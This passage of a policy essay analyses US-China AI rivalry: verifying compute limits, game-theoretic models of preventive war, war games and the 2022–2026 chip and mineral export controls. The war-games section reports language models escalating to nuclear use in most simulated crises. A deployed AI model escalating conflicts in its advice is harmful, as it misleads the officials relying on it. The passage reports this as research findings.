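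Chips that share an electricity meter with a much larger user would not stand out in the readings, so inspectors would have to visit. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would need around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency does. A secret training run concentrated at one site is much easier to find. Training a model with 10^27 operations in two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough power to hide that much demand.

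All this assumes access to the electricity records, which Washington could get for its own territory. Chinese records would also show foreign inspectors how much power arms factories and military bases use, which raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again. Parshall leaves out off-grid electricity, an omission that matters more for a government than for a company. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

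Better algorithms make hidden training easier every year. If they become three times as efficient each year, the current rate Parshall uses, the number of chips needed for a given run halves in less than eight months. If a treaty slowed the improvement to 50% a year, halving would take about 20 months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the necessary compute shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail, while tracking new chips and watching registered ones can continue.

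A treaty could also limit research on algorithms, but monitoring electricity use wouldn't reveal a new idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways such limits could be checked, including methods for finding covert projects. MIRI's draft treaty would use spies, whistleblowers and, as supplementary evidence, interviews, since a secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers who might talk. These methods would expose American cheating more readily than Chinese cheating, because an American engineer with doubts could probably find a journalist, and a Chinese engineer would run a much greater risk by talking.

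Military use of a civilian model is even harder to verify. A company can train a model openly, pass every inspection and then give a copy to the army, which might run it on computers that no treaty covers to choose targets or plan cyberattacks. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to military networks and command posts, which neither government is likely to grant. For similar reasons, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons to face severe political obstacles.

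For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. The United States and China could agree, for example, not to use AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems. Neither would have to inspect the other's models, but each would discover a violation only after the attack had begun.

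## Would a country that is falling behind attack?

A government that cannot tell whether its rival has stopped might decide to stop it by force. The Manhattan trap treats this as a danger of racing, while MAIM relies on the threat of such an attack to keep the peace. A country launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, and a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the other side is about to strike. Since the United States leads in AI, China is the more obvious candidate to launch a preventive attack. But Karl Mueller points out in Perry World House's collection that a country that reached AGI first might also attack, to keep its rivals from catching up.

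### The commitment problem

War is puzzling if leaders are rational. It destroys things both sides want, so there should be a way to divide what they are fighting over that both would prefer to war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons states may fail to reach such a deal.

The first is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it cannot convincingly reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had good intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians might have ruined it. A country with a secret AI cyberweapon would face the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon would help the other side fix the flaws it exploits.

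The second reason is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to use its future strength, but once it is strong it will have good reason to demand more, and nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are better. Fearon stresses that it may do so even if it expects no invasion and judges its rival correctly, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In his account, the United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 to prevent the rise of an oil power with great bargaining leverage, not because it feared an Iraqi invasion of American soil.

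Germany in 1914 is the standard example. Its leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

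### The inequality

In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 a year. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ in every later year. The winner takes everything for good, and the war costs the declining state c. Next year the rising state will demand as much as its rival would give up without a fight, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ). The most it can offer in compensation is the whole prize this year. The declining state therefore gets

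- 1 + δ(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − δc if it accepts
- (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c if it fights

and it fights when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.95 and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50% to 80%. The left side is 0.26. Even if the declining state loses as much from the war as three years of the whole prize is worth, the right side is only 0.0075, so the declining state fights. The loss nearly cancels out of the comparison because the rising state would also exploit its rival's reluctance to fight when making later demands.

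Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a version in which cost matters more. War destroys a share L of the prize permanently, and the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps whatever peace saves. Let p be the rising state's chance of winning now and Δ the amount by which that chance will grow. Fighting now gives the declining state (1 − p)(1 − L) a year on average. If it waits, it has to offer its rival what war would then bring, (p + Δ)(1 − L), and it keeps the rest. For patient states, fighting is better when

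Δ(1 − L) > L

Suppose the declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.45 of the prize to it. If its chance of winning later fell by 10 points, it would still keep 0.46 in peace, so it waits. If its chance fell by 30 points, it would keep only 0.28, so it fights now. It attacks if the expected drop is more than about 11 points. That threshold rises to 25 points if war destroys a fifth of the prize, and if war destroys half, no drop is large enough to make it attack.

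Speed matters because a rising state can compensate its rival in advance by letting it have everything in dispute until the shift is complete. The longer the shift takes, the more this concession is worth to the rival. With the same 30-point shift, a tenth of the prize destroyed and δ at 0.95 a year, the declining state's choices are as follows:

| Years the shift takes | Most it can get by waiting | What it gets by fighting now |
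|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The same loss of power can cause a war if it happens over three years but leave room for a deal if it happens over seven.

Both models describe a fight to the finish, whereas an attack on data centres would be smaller and might not work. Suppose it stops the shift with probability s and costs the attacker a share K of the prize whether or not it works. Stopping the shift is worth Δ(1 − L), so by a simple extension of Powell's condition the attack pays when

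s > K/[Δ(1 − L)]

With L still at a tenth, these are the chances of success an attacker would need.

| Cost of the attack (K) | 10-point shift | 30-point shift | 50-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | Never pays | 37% | 22% |
| 20% | Never pays | 74% | 44% |
| 30% | Never pays | Never pays | 67% |

An attack that only delays the rival is worth much less. An attack certain to delay a 30-point shift by two years, without preventing it, is worthwhile only if the attacker's losses from it are worth less than about 2.6% of the prize. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, which is a reason to expect fewer attacks that bring the attacker large losses but does little to rule out those that bring small ones.

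Powell also describes two ways war can start without a rising rival. A ruling faction may fight because victory would help it stay in power. Or a state may fight because arming itself indefinitely to deter an enemy would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. The second would apply to a government that expected to spend heavily on AI every year just to avoid falling behind.

### How big a shift, and how sudden?

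A shift in this sense would require Beijing to expect its position to get much worse. Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, and a steady gap like that is not such a shift.

Fearon's 2025 essay for Perry World House implies that AI will not add much to the incentive for preventive war between nuclear powers. North Korea has a tiny economy and only 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size and strength decide, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. Even if AI made the American economy several times larger, the United States still could not conquer China safely. In the inequality, Δ is then small and L is enormous, so a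 preventive war makes no sense.

The shift might also be slow. Fearon points out that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, an army still needs money, factories and training before it can use one. Mueller assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrives. That pace is close to the range in which the two countries could reach a deal.

But nuclear weapons protect a country's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take or hold territory that its nuclear-armed rival considers less than vital. His example is better targeting, which could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If Beijing thought AI was about to end its chance of taking Taiwan, it could have a motive for a preventive attack even if it did not believe the United States would ever disarm it.

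Miles Brundage, another contributor, is much more worried than Fearon. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and the diplomacy that made them safer. AI could transform the strategic position within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence, also describes the risk as significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

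Part of this disagreement is about whether capability will jump. Powell shows why that matters, using a dispute over territory in which each concession makes the other side stronger. As long as small concessions cause small changes in power, the two states can keep adjusting their bargain and never fight. But if the next concession is a mountain pass that would transform the military balance, the state that holds the pass may fight to keep it. Automated AI research could be such a threshold if crossing it turned a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

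Leaders will act on what they expect, whether or not Fearon is right about nuclear weapons. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive attack more or less likely. Anthropic's Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, sums up their answer to whether the race will make war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma, because telling officials how much AI may change the world could also give them a reason to attack. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces, but admits that companies seeking investment will probably drown out any government that tries to lower expectations.

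### Does uncertainty help?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, expect uncertainty to discourage drastic action. They think the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and that nobody will be sure how large a lead is or how long it will last. Sarah Kreps argues nearly the reverse, that the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states cannot see each other's progress and assume the worst. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when each was deeply uncertain about the other.

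Powell's condition supports Vaynman and Volpe if governments weigh the odds calmly. Suppose Beijing sees a 20% chance that an American project will bring a 50-point shift and otherwise expects no change. The expected shift is 10 points, just under the 11 needed to justify a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize, so Beijing waits. If new intelligence raises its estimate to 40%, the expected shift is 20 points and Beijing attacks. Kreps would reply that frightened governments treat a one-in-five chance as a certainty instead of averaging like this.

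Kreps proposes making progress faster and more visible so that rivals can follow it and adjust. But clear information calms rivals only if the news is good. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler once it had learned more about what he wanted. The danger would be greatest if China knew for certain that an American project was about to disarm it.

### What an attacker could hope to achieve

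Mueller doubts that China could cripple the American AI industry with a few low-casualty strikes. An attack big enough to do so would be easy to trace and might bring nuclear retaliation. The United States also has many laboratories, so destroying one company's data centres could leave another in the lead. A major attack therefore belongs in the lower rows of the table, where it needs both a very large shift and a good chance of success.

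Defences may not deter sabotage, because they deter an attacker only if it loses something by trying. Mueller warns that some ways of attacking AI would take very little money or effort, and an agent who bribes an employee or corrupts a training run risks far less than a missile crew does. If the attacker loses 1% by attacking, a 4% chance of stopping a 30-point shift is enough to make the attack worthwhile. An attacker that expects to remain hidden also has little reason to fear punishment. The attacks that are easiest to hide are probably the least effective, but they can be worthwhile even with a small chance of success.

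Retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is behind. Mueller compares such a country to a chess player who is happy to trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If both countries lose their best data centres, the one that was about to win loses more. The United States would have to threaten something else that China values, and China might doubt that Washington would go that far in a dispute over computers.

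China also has alternatives to attacking. Mueller suggests that it might let American companies do the expensive pioneering, copy the results, and try to put them to better use. A government with this plan would want American laboratories to survive so that it could spy on them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend would lower s. They also want the United States to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Such countermeasures lower Δ because a breakthrough in the other country then changes the balance less, which gives Washington less reason to attack if it falls behind. Either country could take both steps without trusting the other.

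History gives some reason to expect caution. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, even though the shift in power was large and Moscow could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Mueller notes that successful deterrence is common and that wars between states are rare. But the sample is small. Kempkey and colleagues, writing about the Cold War's proxy conflicts, argue that the risk of a great-power war was high throughout and that the great powers avoided one by managing that risk, sometimes only barely. Mueller also cites Japan in 1941, which attacked a much stronger country because its leaders thought their position would otherwise become hopeless.

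### War games

In the *Intelligence Rising* exercises, teams play governments and AI companies as the technology advances. The facilitators' published lessons draw on 43 games over four years, in which runners-up often turned to conflict. This is the most direct evidence that falling behind makes people aggressive, but it comes from games that last an afternoon. A losing team knows that the game will end soon and that nobody will die, so it has more reason to try something dramatic than a real government, which has to live with the retaliation. The lessons also rest on what the facilitators observed, and players could have behaved differently for many reasons, so the games do not isolate the effect of being behind.

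*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises called Day After AGI. Participants face a crisis for American national or economic security that also marks a step towards transformative AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion. In the Two Moonshots scenario, players' beliefs about first-mover advantage shaped their choices, which agrees with Mueller's emphasis on expectations. Because the participants were working out an American response, the exercise is better evidence about how Washington might reason than about how Beijing might.

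Human players also tend to prefer doing something to doing nothing, and *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) lists this bias among the limits of war games. Waiting is often the sensible choice for a declining state in the tables above, but it is dull to play. A game can still reveal an option that its designers missed or show which belief persuades a team to attack, but it cannot show how often a real government would hold that belief. The share of games that end in war is not an estimate of the chance of war.

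Replacing people with language models does not solve this problem. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three frontier models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so these models do not behave as governments have. League and Dawson ran their own game between AI players in a border crisis and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

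AI models' recommendations could still matter if officials ask them for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 invented scenarios built on simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, so two officials with the same briefing could get opposite advice if their ministries had bought different models. Across all 490 prisoner's dilemmas, many of them not about weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 made the cooperative choice 98% of the time, GPT-5.2 59%, DeepSeek V3.2 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. In the stag hunts, where cooperation should be easier, the average was only 57%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and none of the results predict what Washington or Beijing would do.

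## What chip and mineral controls have provoked and achieved, 2022 to 2026

War games leave out most of the real consequences of a move. Since October 2022, the United States and China have imposed damaging controls on chips and minerals against each other. This exchange is the closest they have come to playing a repeated game over AI. Their record can be compared with three simple patterns. In tit-for-tat, each side copies the other's last move, answering a control with one of similar severity and a concession with another concession. In chicken, one side eventually gives way, and in a spiral, each reply is harsher than the last.

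| Move | Tit-for-tat predicts | Chicken predicts | A spiral predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: US restricts AI chips | Chinese controls of similar weight, soon | China accepts the loss or forces Washington to back down | A harsher Chinese reply | After nine months, China required licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023: US widens the controls | One more Chinese control | China stops replying or Washington retreats | A Chinese ban | After three days, China announced licences for graphite |
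| December 2024: US adds 140 companies to its blacklist | A limited Chinese ban | China stops replying or Washington retreats | A ban, then harsher American controls | After one day, China banned several minerals for the US |
| Autumn 2025: US extends the blacklist to subsidiaries | A reply in kind | Rising threats until one side gives way | Rising threats with no end | Rising threats, then both sides suspended measures |
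| 2025: US allows sales of H20 and then H200 chips | China relaxes something in return | China holds out for better chips | China suspects a trap | Beijing discouraged purchases |
| November 2026: US restricts chip rental abroad | China lets its mineral ban return | The side with more to lose gives way | China brings back the ban and adds to it | China protested and extended its pause |

### Licences, then a ban

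On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their best AI chips to China, and restricted the equipment for making such chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this a landmark in relations between the two countries. Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization, and in May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron. Its first mineral curbs took effect on 1 August that year, requiring exporters to have a licence to ship gallium and germanium, which are used in chips, radar and night-vision equipment. The Netherlands had announced limits on chipmaking machines only days before China announced these licences, so it isn't clear which government Beijing was responding to.

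The American controls had gaps. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too heavily on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could evade by understating the speed or making it adjustable after sale. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese voice-recognition company, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties.

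Washington tightened its chip export controls on 17 October 2023, and three days later China announced that it would require licences for graphite exports. Rhodium Group, a research firm, thought American officials were betting that time was on their side and that diplomacy could manage "an intensifying cycle of retribution".

Both sides imposed heavier restrictions in the next round. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department issued new controls and, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* recounts, added 140 companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. China responded a day later, as The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) notes, by banning exports of dual-use goods to American military users and, in principle, all exports of gallium,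 germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

China's replies got faster, from nine months to three days to one day, and stronger, from licence requirements to a ban. The speed looks like tit-for-tat, and the growing strength looks like a spiral, in which each reply exceeds the provocation. But the American controls had also grown stronger, so each reply might have been proportionate, and there is no common measure for comparing restrictions on gallium with restrictions on graphics chips.

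### The truce of 2025

The exchange sped up after Trump returned to office. On 4 April 2025, two days after he announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and hard drives. Talks in Geneva and London eased tensions for a while. Then on 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. On 9 October China said it would require licences even for some goods made abroad with traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day.

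Three weeks later, on 30 October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce. Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year and cut some tariffs. China suspended the October rare-earth rules and, until 27 November 2026, the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The truce left in place the main American chip controls, the April 2025 licences for rare earths and, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports, the Chinese ban on dual-use exports to American military users.

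This was a spiral until 10 October, and it ended like a game of chicken in which both sides backed down, though perhaps not equally. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) says that China's export controls helped pressure Washington to back down. If Chinese officials believe that, they have good reason to keep the threat of controls available.

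The truce also had an unwritten part. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, describes it as a bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting minerals. Each government could accuse the other of breaking unpublished terms, and American officials did complain that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

### Chips that China hardly bought

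The United States has also tried concessions. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. Critics cited by The Cipher Brief fear that American companies could finance the Chinese AI that replaces them.

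Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and a year after Trump's decision the H200 was selling badly. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent on "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. Under tit-for-tat, China would have relaxed a restriction of its own in return, or at least bought the chips.

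The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives two possible reasons for Beijing's limits on American chips. Beijing may want to protect the market for Huawei and other domestic makers, in which case offering better American chips might undercut Huawei. Or it may be holding out for something better, such as the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In that case, the same offer would hand over much of the American advantage.

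Weak orders for the H200 are poor evidence that China no longer wants American compute, partly because the chip has had competition from better American ones. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, licences to buy the H200 reportedly cap each customer at 75,000 chips, while Chinese companies could rent any number of Blackwells through the cloud. A company that could rent Blackwells had less reason to buy an older chip that its own government disapproved of.

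### The rule of November 2026

Renting chips abroad was legal because the controls covered shipping a chip, not using one remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as the easiest route for anyone the controls were meant to stop. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap, has passed the House again after an earlier version stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, was still mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad.

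On 16 November BIS filed a rule of its own, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
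- Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

BIS counts compute as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would draw about a megawatt, a tenth of the power at which satellites can reliably spot a data centre, so enforcement depends on what data centre operators know and disclose about their customers.

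The rule has large exceptions. Stan reports that Chinese companies can still rent chips for content recommendation and can rent capacity in data centres inside the United States.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected at once, saying on 17 November that the rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides", and promised to take necessary measures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. On 23 November Washington added seven more companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that buys Nvidia chips.

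China could have retaliated simply by letting its pause on the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce instead announced on 24 November that it would extend the pause to 27 January 2027. This is the clearest departure from tit-for-tat in the sequence, and it fits a spiral even less well.

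### Why China held back

Each country's ability to hurt the other may explain why neither wants a complete breakdown, but it can't by itself explain why Beijing retaliated within a day in December 2024 and behaved so differently two years later. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) finds China dominant in critical raw materials and the G7 and its partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. The Straits Times puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99% and its share of natural graphite at about 80%. China already had much the same hold over gallium in December 2024.

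That leverage is also likely to fade, because both governments are using the truce to reduce the dependence that helped produce it. In the chicken matrix, mutual defiance (P) is worse for each side than giving way alone (S). As the United States finds other sources of gallium and China makes more of its own chips, a breakdown becomes less harmful to both. Once P rises above S, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side has a reason to give way.

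The diplomatic calendar explains the extension better than the November rule does. Tariff relief and the pause on China's October 2025 rare-earth rules both expire on 10 January, and analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say that the two-month extension roughly matches the truce. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December. Xi also has a 2027 party leadership congress to prepare for and a purge under way, so a year of calm foreign relations would help him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks China had probably planned the extension in advance and perhaps only announced it early to send Trump a message. If so, the extension itself was barely a response to the November rule.

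Beijing may also have been waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington made up its mind, and that action was still possible.

There is a sound logic to this. Suppose retaliation costs China 3 in lost trade. It wins back 5 if Washington is enforcing the rule strictly and 1 if it isn't, and China thinks the chance of strict enforcement is e. Retaliating at once is then worth

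5e + (1 − e) − 3 = 4e − 2

If China waits two months to see whether enforcement is strict, it can retaliate only if it is. If the delay lowers China's payoff by 0.2 in that case, waiting is worth e(5 − 3 − 0.2), or 1.8e. With these invented figures, China should wait unless it is more than 91% sure of strict enforcement. If the delay lowered the payoff by 1 instead, perhaps because Chinese companies lost a training run they couldn't restart, the threshold would fall to 67%.

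The exceptions probably also gave Beijing less reason to retaliate, since a Chinese company that loses its data centre in Malaysia may still be able to rent one in Virginia. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says China has kept "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip control goes further.

The best explanations for China's restraint look like the calendar and a wish to see how the US enforces its rules, and the next few months should help to distinguish them. The Chinese pause ends on 27 January, about three weeks before existing data centres must have licences. If BIS refuses most of those licences and China still extends the pause after the G20 summit and the January deadlines have passed, the calendar was not holding it back. If China brings back the ban soon after the refusals, it was probably waiting to see enforcement.

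### A government with two policies

The table treats "the US" as one player. For much of 2026, though, the Treasury and Commerce departments were pursuing different policies towards China.

BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was passing restricted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act since the autumn of 2025. Its sources say Lutnick resisted because blacklisting Megaspeed might escalate the trade war. According to the same report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick about it two days after the midterm elections, though the Commerce Department says this conversation never happened. By then, Commerce had not added any companies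 to the Entity List for more than a year.

On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence reportedly suspects her of spying for China; Beijing calls the suspicion groundless. The next day Bessent said on television that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). The New York Times reported that Commerce had stopped its investigation after Nvidia intervened, but a person familiar with the investigation denied this to the Associated Press.

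The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote-access rule three days after Bessent's complaint. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

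Washington's actions conflicted even within a single day, 23 November, when China received both an escalation and a reassurance. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board brought Huang back that day and that Commerce posted the Megaspeed listing within hours. The White House had helped with Huang's return. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump phoned Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. Wilder thinks Beijing saw the return of one of its "best friends in the United States" as a huge victory.

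This is a problem for all three patterns, because each assumes that the other side can learn something about a government's strategy from its moves. To Beijing, a year without new listings would have looked like Washington keeping its side of the truce. If Curi and Caputo's sources are right, keeping the truce was one of Lutnick's reasons for not adding any, but he was also reportedly close to Huang. The November rule would have looked like a decision to abandon the truce, but it followed an election defeat, a scandal and a shift of power from one department to another, none of which had much to do with anything China had done that month.

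Strict tit-for-tat works poorly against such moves. Suppose both countries play it in the prisoner's dilemma and one American department defects against the president's wishes. China retaliates in the next round, the United States retaliates in the round after that, and they keep alternating indefinitely. Each country's payoff then alternates between 4 and 1, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. A player that overlooks an occasional defection avoids this cycle but risks being exploited. Zhou said that Beijing recognises that American agencies have "different practices", which suggests that Chinese officials were making some allowance for unauthorised moves.

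Trump can promise Xi that he will hold off on new controls, but Congress may impose them anyway. Legislators from both parties attacked Nvidia at a Senate hearing on 3 December, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

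China isn't a single player either. Its government tells companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies try hard to use American ones. One of the seven firms Washington put on its export blacklist in November, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

### How much gets through

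At the December hearing, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

The scale is much less certain. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as Taiwan-China trade only in China's figures. The same customs category includes ordinary servers, which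 are legal, but the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

Their estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is hard to reconcile with others. That much power would run more than a million H100s. The Institute for Progress had forecast that smuggling would supply about 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. If a million H100s were 7% of the total, the total would be equivalent to over 14 million, five times a recent estimate of all the compute China can use. Either smuggling supplies a much larger share than the institute forecast, or the 1.5-gigawatt estimate is too high.

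A lot of compute has reached Chinese companies without any smuggling. Pao describes one large case in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (2026). The Chinese server maker Inspur was put on the Entity List in 2023, but its Californian subsidiary Aivres was not. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of equipment to Southeast Asia, where much of it served ByteDance and Alibaba. The Institute for Progress expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives a forecast of remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

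Estimates of China's compute therefore depend on whether they include what it rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the compute that China owns at less than 5% of what the United States owns. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented and smuggled chips and estimates the total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, or an eighth of the world's compute, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis estimates that Chinese AI services need at least about 431,000 H100s to run, plus a training cluster of about 128,000. Because this is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the larger figure, but the gap between the two could include many hidden or idle chips.

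The November rule has already had some effect on these routes. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also think the largest source of diverted chips may be re-exports from the United States, which new licences for Malaysia would do little to stop.

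### Weaker, or more self-reliant?

Supporters of controls say China's chip industry is falling further behind. According to testimony from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The testimony attributes much of China's lag to American and allied controls.

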